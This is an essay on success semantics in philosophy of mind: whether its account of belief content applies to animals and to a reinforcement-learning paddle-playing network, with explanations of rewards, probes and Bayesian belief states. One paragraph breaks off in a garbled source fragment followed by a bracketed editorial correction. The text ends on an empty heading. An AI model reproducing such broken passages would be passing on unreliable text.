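# Success semantics as a criterion for belief in animals and game-playing policies

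## The question of belief without language

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind that explains what beliefs are about. It holds, roughly, that a belief is true in just those circumstances in which the actions it leads to would get its owner what it wants. The theory doesn't require language, so philosophers have used it to credit animals with beliefs, and it also seems to apply to computer systems that act. The idea goes back to an example in Frank Ramsey's contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now leaves such caterpillars alone. Ramsey wrote that one can say the chicken believes them to be poisonous, and mean merely that it abstains from eating them because of those experiences. He suggested that this behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars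 are poisonous. He then turned to the beliefs that people express in words, which were the ones he wanted to discuss.

Like the chicken, an artificial neural network that plays a simple video game is a minimal agent, meaning that it acts on its surroundings without language or reflection. In the game, a ball falls down the screen, and the network, which receives the screen as a grid of numbers, slides a paddle left or right along the bottom edge to meet it. Nobody programmed a rule for where to put the paddle. The network learned to play well over a great many games in which good outcomes earned points. An observer's remark that the network thinks the ball will land on the left would prove little, since a driver will also say that the car thinks its door is open. What would make it right to say that the chicken or the network believes something?

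### Belief, content and error

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. It need not involve reflection, doubt or fervour. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. They are interesting because they affect what people do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would have no reason to get up. Two years after his chicken example, Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces the phrase to his reading of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce.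 A belief, then, is a state that represents the world as being some way and, together with what its owner wants, guides action.

A state's content is what it represents. The content of Sydney's belief is that there is beer in the fridge. The belief's truth condition is how the world must be for it to be true, which here means that there must be beer in the fridge. For a belief this simple, someone who knows the truth condition knows nearly everything about the content. But beliefs with the same truth condition can differ in content. That one plus one equals two and that the cosine of zero is one are both true in every possible circumstance, yet a child can believe the first without having heard of cosines. A theory that gives a belief's truth condition may therefore leave some of its content undetermined.

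Desires have content too, and Sydney's desire is about beer just as her belief is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way its owner believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way its owner wants. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Sydney's belief was mistaken, whereas her desire is unfulfilled but not mistaken.

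Any account of what gives a belief its content has to cover false beliefs as well as true ones. Bertrand Russell had held that when someone perceives that a knife is to the left of a book, the object of the perception is a fact. He could not say the same of judgment, because people can judge falsely. Someone may judge that Caesar died in his bed, though there is no such fact. Ramsey extended this difficulty to reports of perception. Suppose an onlooker reports that a man perceives the knife to be on the left, when it is actually on the right. The report is false, but it means exactly what it would have meant had it been true. Its meaning therefore cannot consist in a link to a fact, since in this case the fact does not exist.

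Many things carry information but cannot misrepresent. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan gives the examples of tree rings, which in a sense represent the tree's age, and smoke, which represents fire. If a tree skips a ring in a dry year and a forester underestimates its age as a result, the mistake is the forester's.

This gives a first test for the two minimal agents. Suppose the chicken passes up a harmless caterpillar that looks like the nasty kind. It has missed a meal, and it seems fair to call that the chicken's error. Suppose a programmer adds a fake second ball to the screen and the paddle moves to meet it. Perhaps the network was wrong about where the ball was. Or perhaps it responded to bright pixels exactly as it always does, and only the spectators, who know what the game is supposed to be, see a mistake. Anyone who credits the network with beliefs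 needs to explain why the first description is better.

### Having beliefs, and what they are about

Whether a system has beliefs at all is a different question from what those beliefs are about. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, separates the corresponding questions about meaning: what makes a thing (a mental state, a stop sign, a sentence) meaningful at all, and what gives it its particular meaning. An answer to the first need not answer the second. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, draws a similar distinction between what it is for an internal state to function as a representation and how that state gets its meaning.

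Philosophers who agree that a state represents something often disagree about what it represents. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, a state inside the frog triggers a lash of the tongue. As Egan recounts, philosophers who explain content by biological function accept that this state represents something, and at various times they have proposed that it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. These proposals give the state different truth conditions, so a pellet rolled past the frog makes it wrong on the first proposal and right on the last. Similarly, the chicken might believe that the caterpillars are poisonous, or only that they taste foul, and the network's internal states might concern the ball, a patch of pixels, or the best place for the paddle.

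Something can also have content without being a belief. The direction of a honeybee's dance represents the location of flowers to the bees that watch it, but the dance is not something the bee believes. Assigning contents to a system's states also does not show that those states represent anything. Cummins points to the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, which can specify a truth condition for every sentence of a language without explaining why the sentences have truth conditions at all. Similarly, a researcher could draw up an accurate table pairing each internal state of the paddle network with a position of the ball, and the network might still represent nothing.

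Success semantics is, on its face, a theory of what beliefs are about. It starts from a state that guides action and specifies what would have to be the case for that state to be true. Using it to decide which systems have beliefs is a further step, and one that may have a serious drawback. If every system whose behaviour succeeds under some condition thereby believes that the condition holds, a great many systems have beliefs. The step is still tempting because, as Cummins remarks of the theories he examines, a theory of how things get their particular meanings usually brings with it an obvious theory of which things have meaning, namely those to which it assigns one.

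Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Representationalists hold that beliefs are representations inside the mind that help to cause behaviour. Their opponents hold that to have a belief is to be disposed to act and react in a certain pattern, whatever goes on inside. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Daniel Dennett, a chess program almost always plays to bring its queen out early, yet nothing in its code represents that aim, which emerges from many specific strategies working together. Someone who cares only about patterns of behaviour has some reason to say the program believes that its queen should come out early, while a representationalist will want to look inside the program first. The definition of belief given above leans towards representationalism because it requires a state that represents, so a system's internal workings matter as well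 as its behaviour.

Most views on both sides leave room for believers without language, although Donald Davidson, the best-known opponent of the idea, argued that Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*|

[Correction: the unfinished paragraph above contains a broken source marker; the paragraph below replaces it.]

Most views on both sides allow that a creature without language can have beliefs. Donald Davidson, however, argued that a creature must have a language to have beliefs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*.

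### Policies, rewards and text prediction

The paddle network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and changes so as to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers, starts with an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, the information the environment passes to it (here, the numbers that make up the screen). An observation may leave out a lot. For example, a single still frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent then acts, the action changes the environment, and the agent receives a new observation. The policy is the mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does.

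A reward is a number that arrives after an action, say 1 when the paddle returns the ball and 0 otherwise. Most useful actions earn nothing at the time. Haas's example is coffee: drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to the drinking. The value of a situation s under a policy is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

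V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the current value. Some methods, such as deep Q-learning, train a network to estimate such values for each available action.

The researcher chooses the reward to convey what the agent is to achieve, so the reward is not necessarily what the agent wants. After training, the policy plays the same way even with the reward switched off. Nobody gives animals a score, however, and Haas notes that researchers still debate how brains turn a taste or a warm touch into reward.

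Training to predict text works differently. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The text supplies the right answer at every step, and the model's guess does not affect the text that follows. The paddle network receives only rewards, and its moves change the game it faces next. Today's leading language models are first trained to predict text, and developers then train them further with rewards for what they produce. "Text-trained" therefore refers to the first stage, before a model has learned anything from the results of its actions.

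### Probes and interventions

A network converts each input into a large set of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the environment from those activations, such as whether the ball is in the left half of the screen. If the probe does well on screens it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that fact. The network may not use that information, just as a tree's rings record its age without the tree using the record.

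An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations. Researchers might alter them until the probe reads "right" while the ball on the screen is still on the left. If the paddle then moves right, that is evidence that the state the probe detects helps control the action.

### Bayesian belief states

Engineers have their own use for the word "belief". A Bayesian belief state is a probability distribution over hidden states of the environment, meaning those that the observations do not reveal. Suppose the ball passes behind a block and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. A light flashes in 80 per cent of cases when the ball is on the left and in 20 per cent when it is on the right. The light flashes. Bayes's rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of a flash in that case and divides by the total:

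P(left | flash) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The new belief state assigns a probability of 0.8 to the ball being on the left and 0.2 to it being on the right. It does not represent the ball as being on the left, so if the ball comes out on the right, the distribution was not false in the way that a belief would have been. A statistician can also calculate such a distribution on paper for a game that no system is playing. Even if a network's activations encoded a Bayesian belief state, it would therefore remain an open question whether the network believes anything.

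The two notions are connected through action. In the posthumous collection *The Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, Ramsey (1931) took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it, and he linked a degree of one third to a bet at 2 to 1. Philosophers still dispute whether plain belief reduces to such degrees. A high probability does not seem to be enough for plain belief. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may assign a probability of 0.9999 to losing and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school.

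## How the success of actions is supposed to fix what a belief is about

In his remark about the chicken, in his half of the Ramsey and Moore symposium, Ramsey suggested that one might call "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" a belief that p, where p is any way the world might be, such as the caterpillars being poisonous. Leaving the caterpillars alone is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so by this definition the chicken's leaving them alone is a belief that they are poisonous.

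The belief here is the behaviour itself, not a state inside the chicken that produces it. Ramsey wrote only that the idea "might well be held" for this kind of belief, then moved on to beliefs in words, which he thought the most proper subject for logical criticism. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes Ramsey to have ruled that the approach should not extend to beliefs in words. Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, think it unclear that he would have agreed with that restriction. Ramsey's text supports their reading, since he stated a preference about what to discuss and gave no argument that the formula fails for verbal beliefs. At the end of his paper he even wrote that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead, though he was certain of nothing more definite.

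### From the chicken to every belief

In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a theory of all beliefs. For Whyte, a belief is a state that causes actions, and an action succeeds when it fulfils the desire behind it. In the formula Nanay quotes from him, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it would cause when combined with any given desire fulfils that desire. The formula also covers actions the believer never performs but would perform if she wanted something different.

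These merely possible actions matter because a false belief can lead to success by luck. Someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five will still catch it if her watch is an hour fast. But if she has other reasons to act on the same belief, such as meeting a friend off that train who has no such watch, she will sooner or later fail. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, therefore identify the truth condition with the state of the world that an agent relies on, which stays the same across all the desires she might act on.

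The formula applies only to full belief. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5 and stays at home because she doesn't want to risk a wet picnic. She gets what she wants whether or not it rains, so we can't tell from her success what her partial belief is about. Dokic and Engel answer that the formula gives the content the state would have if it were a full belief, and that someone can believe a content to some degree only if that content is already fixed.

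### A worked example

Suppose a farm dog is in an internal state, B1, and an observer wants to know what B1 is about. She holds B1 fixed and varies what the dog wants. For each desire, she works out what the dog would do and how the world would have to be for that action to get the dog what it wants. She then looks for what these success conditions have in common.

| What the dog wants | What it would do | Other belief involved | When the action succeeds |
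|---|---|---|---|
| A drink | Run behind the barn and lap | B2: the pond's water is fresh | The pond is behind the barn and its water is fresh |
| To cool off | Run behind the barn and wade in | B3: the pond's water is cold | The pond is behind the barn and its water is cold |
| To chase ducks | Run behind the barn and charge at the bank | B4: there are ducks on the pond | The pond is behind the barn and there are ducks on it |

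All three success conditions require the pond to be behind the barn, so that is B1's truth condition. If the farmer fills in the pond and digs a new one across the road, all three runs fail, and B1 is false.

The observer needs more than the first row to reach this result, because the dog's run for a drink depends on B1 and B2 together, and its success condition doesn't show which state is about the pond's location and which is about its water. Nanay describes the standard solution as a set of simultaneous equations. In algebra, x + y = 10 has many solutions, but adding x − y = 2 leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. Similarly, B1's content is whatever guarantees a drink if B2 is true, a cool dog if B3 is true and a duck chase if B4 is true. B2 also contributes to other actions, such as drinking from a ditch that the pond feeds, and these help settle its content.

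*Tempered Pragmatism* (Rumfitt 2016) examines the philosopher D. H. Mellor's version of the theory, which uses a different desire to tell apart two beliefs that lead to the same action. A woman walks to the pub for a cider because she believes that it is open and that it has cider. Her walk depends equally on both beliefs. If she wanted a beer instead, the belief that the pub is open would still help cause her to go there, but the belief about cider would not.

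The more desires the observer can vary, the more specific the content assigned to the belief. If the dog only ever wanted to drink and cool off, a big enough tank of water would serve it as well as a pond, so B1 would be about water and not about a pond in particular. The chicken's belief is harder to specify, since Ramsey describes only one thing that the chicken does. Leaving the caterpillars alone would be just as useful if they stung as if they were poisonous, so the chicken's behaviour gives no reason to prefer "poisonous" to "bad for chickens".

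The procedure also assumes that the observer knows what the dog wants. If a desire is for whatever the agent's actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, then beliefs get their content from desires and desires get theirs from beliefs. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, treats this circle as one of the theory's main problems. Whyte tried to break it by starting with simple desires. On his account, a simple desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and also makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. The repetition condition matters because many things can end a desire. In an example from *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a pint of sour milk may well end a desire for food, but without making anyone more likely to drink sour milk again.

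Imitation chocolate is still a problem, because it can satisfy a desire for chocolate and reinforce the habit of buying it just as real chocolate would. Shojaeenejad therefore starts from desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. A dog or a chicken can have such desires without any beliefs about the taste, assuming it has experiences at all, but this approach has no starting point for an agent that has none.

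### Obstacles that nobody thought of

The dog can fail even when all its beliefs are true. Suppose the farmer puts up a fence between the barn and the pond overnight. The pond is still there and its water is fresh, but the dog goes thirsty. It had no false belief about the fence because it had no beliefs about fences. Robert Brandom raised this objection in 1994. Simon Blackburn pressed it in 2005, writing of "unknown and unthought-of obstacles waiting to trip her up" in a passage that Nanay quotes. Dokic and Engel discuss John Perry's example of drinking from a glass. On the moon, where gravity is weaker, the water might fly all over the drinker's face. If every failure had to come from a false belief, then anyone who successfully drank from a glass would need a true belief about the strength of gravity.

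The objection is fundamental because Whyte's formula equates a belief's truth condition with what guarantees success. If the pond's being behind the barn does not guarantee that the dog gets a drink, then it is not B1's truth condition. Whyte replied that an agent always acts on a further belief that nothing stands in the way. When the dog runs into the fence, this "no-impediment belief" is the false one.

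Nanay argues that the reply fails however Whyte defines no-impediment beliefs. Suppose they are beliefs that an agent needs in order to be moved to act. Someone who thinks the kitchen cupboard is locked won't go to it for cookies, but this shows only that she must not believe there is an obstacle, which is different from believing there is none. People also act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding, and being right about that doesn't guarantee success. Suppose instead that a no-impediment belief is whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the agent's other beliefs were true. Then true beliefs guarantee success only because Whyte has defined them that way, and the formula is empty.

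Mellor's version faces a similar difficulty. He holds that the pub's being open is enough for getting a cider "in its circumstances", meaning given everything else that getting one depends on. Rumfitt objects that Mellor needs an independent account of which circumstances these are. If they are simply the ones in which one gets a cider whenever the pub is open, the theory is trivial. Rumfitt finds a more informative account in Mellor's text, but argues that it makes the theory false.

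No-impediment beliefs seem even less plausible for animals than for people. The thought that nothing will get in the way is more abstract than the thought that the pond is behind the barn, and it would be strange if a dog needed the first to have the second. Dokic and Engel try to make the requirement less demanding by treating the extra beliefs as implicit. A woman who raises a glass is thereby in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table, even if she never considered the possibility. She implicitly believes it, in their sense, because her experience of acting would justify the belief if she formed it. But González de Prado Salas (*Still Unsuccessful*, 2018) points out that this works only when the action succeeds. Whyte's formula needs a false belief to explain why she fails when the glass is glued down, and failing to lift a glass gives nobody a reason to believe that it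 wasn't glued.

### Why more actions may not be enough

González de Prado Salas doesn't accept that the theory becomes empty when the beliefs behind an action include a no-impediment belief, the belief that nothing is in the way. It may be trivial that an action succeeds when all the beliefs behind it are true, but comparing several actions could still show what one of the beliefs contributes. He objects instead that the comparison never separates that belief's truth condition from the absence of obstacles.

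His example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone who acts on it to cook pasta will fail if the pasta is rotten, so the success condition of cooking includes that the pasta isn't rotten. A second action shows that the belief isn't about the pasta's condition, because she can use the same water to set the 100-degree mark on a thermometer whatever state the pasta is in. Salt in the water could spoil the thermometer reading but not the cooking, so the absence of salt isn't part of what the belief is about either. Very low air pressure would spoil both, because it lowers the temperature at which water boils. She could find a third action that low pressure doesn't affect, but then some other obstacle might hinder all three.

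The same thing happens with the dog. The new fence blocks every run in the table, so the three success conditions have in common that the pond is behind the barn and no fence is in the way. A further desire would help. If the dog also wanted to stay dry, B1 would lead it to keep away from the back of the barn, and the fence wouldn't affect whether that worked. But the dog would need a suitable desire and action for every possible obstacle. González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is especially pressing for animals and young children, who put each of their representations to few uses. Adults face it too, since one can always imagine a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions a person is disposed to perform.

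The wizard is a problem for Whyte's formula, however far-fetched, because the formula requires a guarantee, and a condition that ensures success only when nothing odd happens does not guarantee it. Fences are also ordinary, so the problem is not limited to odd cases. Some philosophers restrict the formula to normal conditions, which they define as those to which evolution has adapted the organism. This would exclude the wizard, and perhaps the fence, but it would make what an animal believes depend on its ancestors' history as well as on what it does.

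Blackburn gave up the guarantee. On his version, part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. A bird's representation is about an insect because the insect's whereabouts help to explain the catch. An unexpected gust that spoils the catch is therefore not a counterexample. González de Prado Salas objects that the air also helps to explain the catch, and may help to explain everything the bird does based on this representation. Explanations of a catch usually leave out the air, but a biologist who studies flight would include it, and what the bird represents should not depend on the biologist's interests.

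### Nanay's narrower theory

Nanay concludes that success semantics fails for beliefs, and he applies it instead to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open her hand wide enough, and its weight to lift with the right force. Nanay thinks that animals have such states too, since they chase prey and run from predators.

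Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs by describing a demonstration found in science museums. A visitor puts on goggles that shift everything she sees to the left and tries to throw a basketball into a basket. At first she throws too far to the left, but after several attempts she gets the ball in. When she takes the goggles off, she misses again and has to relearn the throw. Nanay argues that while she relearns, the basket looks to be in the same place and her beliefs about where it is stay the same, but something that guides her arm changes. If this were a belief, it would have to fit with her other beliefs about the basket, and it would not have changed while they stayed the same.

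Nanay also weakens the link with success. A correct pragmatic representation doesn't guarantee that the action will succeed (the apple might explode), but it makes success more likely:

P(success | representation correct) > P(success | representation incorrect)

A correct pragmatic representation has to make the action it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. A true belief that the cookies are in the cupboard fails this test, because it helps only if the person's other beliefs don't mislead her. The content of a pragmatic representation is the condition that raises the action's probability of success in this way. Reaching for an apple is part of grasping it, and a correct representation makes both more likely to succeed, so Nanay specifies that the relevant action is the largest one that passes the test, which here is the grasp.

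The resulting contents are limited. A woman might want to slap Archibald Leach without knowing that he is Cary Grant. Nanay accepts that the same pragmatic representation would guide her hand whether she thought of him as Leach or as Grant. It represents how far away the face is and which way it is turned, but not whose face it is.

González de Prado Salas argues that even this theory doesn't deliver definite contents. Suppose a frog represents a fly as being at a certain spot and shoots its tongue there. Success is more likely if the fly is at that spot, but also if it is somewhere in the frog's half of the world. Success is also more likely if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than if it isn't, because a gust might carry the tongue there, and a fly that isn't there could be anywhere in the universe. The frog's state therefore ends up with incompatible contents, since the fly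 cannot be in both places.

One could choose the condition that raises the probability of success most. Suppose the frog catches 90% of flies when the fly is where it aims, and 99% when there is also no wind and no falling leaf in the way. The chosen condition would then include the absence of wind, leaves and every other obstacle, which is the list Nanay weakened the theory to avoid. Shojaeenejad combines Nanay's idea with Whyte's, starting from whole sets of beliefs and asking what makes success more likely when the entire set is accurate. But calm air also makes success more likely for a whole set of beliefs, so the frog example seems to count against this version too.

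Foxall and Pinheiro doubt that psychologists could test claims about pragmatic representations. They argue that researchers can establish the content of such a state only through what people say they believe, and that without these reports they would be inferring the content from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If they are right, psychologists could not test claims about a frog's pragmatic representations. They also raise the case of a robot that can grasp a cup. Either the robot performs no actions, or it has mental states that represent the cup, or an agent can act without such states.

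González de Prado Salas accepts that the theory can still account for one kind of content, that of representations of what an action will achieve. For example, the representation that this glass affords a drink could be true if and only if drinking from the glass would now succeed. Obstacles are then no longer a problem, because anything that would stop the drink also makes the representation false. Likewise, the dog might represent that running behind the barn will get it a drink, and the fence correctly makes that representation false. He allows that contents like this may be enough to describe what some animals represent, but he sees no way to get from them to the belief that there is water in the glass.

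The theory is therefore safest where an agent's states are closely tied to particular actions, as they may be in very simple creatures, but such states fall short of belief. If a dog represented only that running behind the barn gets it a drink, it would have no reason to run there to cool off on a hot day. B1 looks like a belief because the dog can use it to get a drink, swim or chase ducks. Whyte's formula was meant for exactly this kind of state, but there is no agreed way to stop it from including facts about fences in the state's content. José Luis Bermúdez, however, thinks the theory works better for animals' representations than for human beliefs.

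## Crediting animals with beliefs by this criterion

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson took up the example and argued that such remarks, though natural and useful, do not show that the dog believes anything.

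### Davidson and Stich against animal belief

One of the arguments Couto (2022) attributes to Davidson concerns how finely people distinguish beliefs. Someone can believe that Superman caught Lois Lane without believing that Clark Kent did, although Superman is Clark Kent, and can say which she believes. If a dog barks up at an oak that is also the oldest tree in the garden, it cannot say whether it thinks a cat is up the oak or up the oldest tree, and its barking doesn't show which.

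Davidson also relied on holism, the view that a belief gets its content from its connections with many other beliefs. To believe anything about trees, a creature would need a stock of other beliefs about them, such as that they have leaves and roots and don't fly. Davidson gave no fixed list, but he saw no reason to credit a creature with beliefs about trees if it had none of this background. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that nobody can say how rich the background must be, and that a poor one might support states somewhat like beliefs.

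Davidson's case against animal belief rests mostly on an argument about the concept of belief. Because beliefs can be false, he held that a believer must grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be, and so must have the concept of belief. He thought a creature could get this concept only by comparing its own view of a shared world with someone else's, which takes language. Correcting an animal's behaviour does not give it the concept. Davidson compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither the dog nor the tub learns that anything was incorrect.

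In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies argues that this argument depends on an ambiguity. Having the concept of belief might mean understanding that other minds can be mistaken, or only having some idea of a world independent of oneself. She draws on research with children and animals to argue that at least one premise is false on each reading. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. She also asks why speech should be the only evidence that counts, since a rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients never get one and many rashes have other causes.

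Couto thinks that Davidson denied only that anyone could confirm that animals have thoughts, not that they have them. People can predict the dog's barking by crediting it with a belief about the cat, but they could also predict a heat-seeking missile's path by crediting it with beliefs about its target. Davidson did call one version of his argument a proposal that nobody need accept, but he also wrote that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another, which is hard to read as a claim about evidence. Still, the position Couto attributes to Davidson is a more awkward objection to success semantics than the claim that animals have no thoughts, because an observer who applies the theory to a dog has only the dog's behaviour to go on.

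Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, finds it as reasonable to explain a dog's behaviour by beliefs and desires as a person's, but he has difficulty saying what the dog believes. In his example, Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone and later paws at the spot. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he can't tell a real bone from a good fake made of plastic and flavoured soy. Nobody would credit a person that ignorant with beliefs about bones.

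David Armstrong, another philosopher, had suggested that animal psychologists might one day discover what Fido's own concepts are. Stich imagines that they can list every shape, texture and chemical property that makes Fido respond to something as he does to a bone. The list still doesn't give them a sentence that states his belief, because nobody could believe that an object had those properties without knowing some organic chemistry. People can state another creature's belief, Stich argues, only if it shares a large part of their own network of beliefs. Fido may therefore have states that function as beliefs but have no content that a human sentence expresses. Stich answers the question in his title by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." The ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether such states are beliefs.

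Stich adds that such a state would be hard to call true or false, since people normally give a belief's truth condition by finding a sentence that expresses the belief. Success semantics offers another way to identify the truth condition, through the conditions under which Fido's pawing gets him what he wants. Those conditions do not depend on whether any English sentence matches the way he thinks.

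### Bermúdez's answer

Bermúdez applied success semantics to animals, human infants and early hominids in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He first rejected two other accounts of how they might think. One was the language of thought hypothesis, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which holds that thinking consists of drawing inferences in an inner code that resembles a language. If dogs have such a code, they can think even though they can't speak. Bermúdez objected, in a passage Fodor quotes in his review for the London Review of Books, that the hypothesis gives no clue about how to attribute thoughts to a creature without language. A researcher could know that a dog has sentences in its head without knowing what they mean.

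The other view was minimalism, which Bermúdez put together from the work of Michael Dummett, Adrian Cussins and John Campbell. According to *Životinjska vjerovanja* (Šepić, 2022), minimalists hold that an animal's thoughts have no internal structure and concern only the here and now. On this view, a dog could see a bone as something to chew, but it couldn't lie in the kitchen and think about a bone in the garden. Bermúdez argues that minimalism leaves too much out. According to *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* (Butterfill, 2004), he holds that some animals reason about the consequences of their actions and have thoughts with parts. An explanation of what a dog does in one garden should help to predict what it will do in another. Bermúdez thinks this is possible only if some part of the dog's thought, such as the part about bones, is the same in both places. Gareth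 Evans's generality constraint is stronger, since it requires that a thinker can recombine such parts freely.

Bermúdez then defines the contents of beliefs and desires together, as Dutkowska (2015) explains in *Epistemologiczno-eksplanacyjny wymiar problemu niejęzykowych myśli w koncepcji José Luisa Bermúdeza*. A belief's content is its utility condition, the state of affairs that would have to hold for the desires combined with it to be satisfied. A desire's content is the state of affairs that would, in the right way, end the behaviour the desire causes. If a deer walks to a stream, drinks and stops searching, it wanted a drink and believed that there was water in the stream.

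An observer has to work out an animal's beliefs and desires together because, as Bennett points out in *Reading minds in behaviour*, behaviour shows what an animal wants only given what it believes, and vice versa. A dog that walks past its bowl may not be hungry, or it may think the bowl is empty. An observer with enough freedom to adjust both could make any behaviour fit any belief. Bennett describes two restraints on this freedom. Animals' desires are fairly steady and change for reasons an observer can know about, as when a dog that wanted food an hour ago has since gorged itself. Their beliefs should also be related in some way to their surroundings and what they can sense.

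Dutkowska lists three advantages of the theory. First, an observer can discover a utility condition without access to the animal's mind. Second, the theory describes how an animal fits its environment without describing any representations inside it. Third, it begins with whole thoughts. A theory that began with separate representations of a bone and of being underground would have to explain how they combine, since a dog could have both without thinking that the bone is underground. The drawback of leaving out internal representations is that a utility condition does not show that the animal has any state with that content.

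Bermúdez doesn't think success semantics is right for people who speak a language. Butterfill describes Bermúdez's strategy as recycling a failed theory. A theory too limited to account for human thought may still fit a creature whose thought has the same limits. Bermúdez uses the same strategy for negation. Some philosophers have held that "not" modifies predicates and never whole sentences. This is probably wrong about the human concept, but an ape might have a simpler concept that works that way.

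Bermúdez (2007) argues in the chapter "The Limits of Thinking Without Words" that a creature can think about a thought only by way of a sentence in a public language. He concludes that animals cannot think about thoughts, and that they also lack thoughts involving "every" or the full sense of "not". Their remaining thoughts are simple ones about their surroundings, and whether these are true often affects whether the animal gets what it wants. By contrast, few of a person's actions will ever depend on her belief that there is no largest prime number. Animals are still not an easy case for success semantics, because they too can meet unforeseen obstacles.

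### A dog and a buried sausage

Suppose a dog watches its owner bury a sausage in a corner of the yard. When the owner lets it out an hour later, the dog runs to that corner, digs up the sausage, eats it and stops digging. By Bermúdez's definition, the dog wanted to eat, because eating ended the digging. If the dog had sniffed the sausage and wandered off, then by the same definition it would have wanted only to smell it.

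To find out what the dog believed, an observer can check each proposed content for cases in which it would be true but the dig would fail, or false but the dig would succeed. She can exclude any content for which she finds such a case.

| Proposed content | Test case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| There is a smell of sausage in that corner | The owner has taken the sausage and left its greasy wrapper | True, but the dog gets no meal, so excluded |
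| The owner buried food in that corner | A fox has since dug it up | True, but the dog gets no meal, so excluded |
| There is a sausage in that corner | The owner has swapped it for cheese, which the dog likes just as much | False, but the dog gets a meal, so excluded |
| There is food in the corner on the left | The dog comes in by the side gate, so the shed is on its right | Excluded if the dog runs to the shed and eats |
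| There is food in that corner | All of the above | Not excluded |
| There is food in that corner and no paving slab on top of it | The owner has laid a slab there | Not excluded |
| There is food in the corner where the owner proposed to his wife | None, since it is the same corner | Not excluded |

The side gate is useful because the original dig fits both "on the left" and "by the shed". If the dog turned left and found nothing, the observer would exclude "by the shed" instead. Bermúdez's procedure for choosing between rival contents is similar. In Dutkowska's example, a researcher explaining how a rat gets food in a maze lists the possible descriptions of the belief's utility condition, then does the same for the rat's behaviour in other places with a similar layout. The best candidate is the description that appears in both lists and gives the simplest and most powerful explanation of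 the rat's behaviour.

The slab is the kind of obstacle that caused problems for Whyte's formula, and this procedure doesn't solve them. The corner where the owner proposed raises a different problem. Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation*, accepts that a utility condition is a state of affairs, which stays the same however anyone describes it. After identifying it, a researcher must therefore still find out how the animal apprehends it. New situations can help, as the side gate did, but only if two ways of apprehending the food would lead the dog to act differently.

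The method can handle Stich's fake bones. Suppose Fido digs up a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy and gnaws it as contentedly as a real one. The fake has satisfied his desire by Bermúdez's definition, so his belief was true. The belief was about something bone-like to gnaw, which includes fakes. Fido's inability to tell fakes from bones therefore makes the truth condition of his belief broader, but not indefinite. However, Stich's list of shapes and chemicals would pick out exactly the same objects, and we cannot tell from Fido's success whether "something bone-like to gnaw" is any closer to how he thinks of them.

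### Fodor's and Butterfill's criticisms

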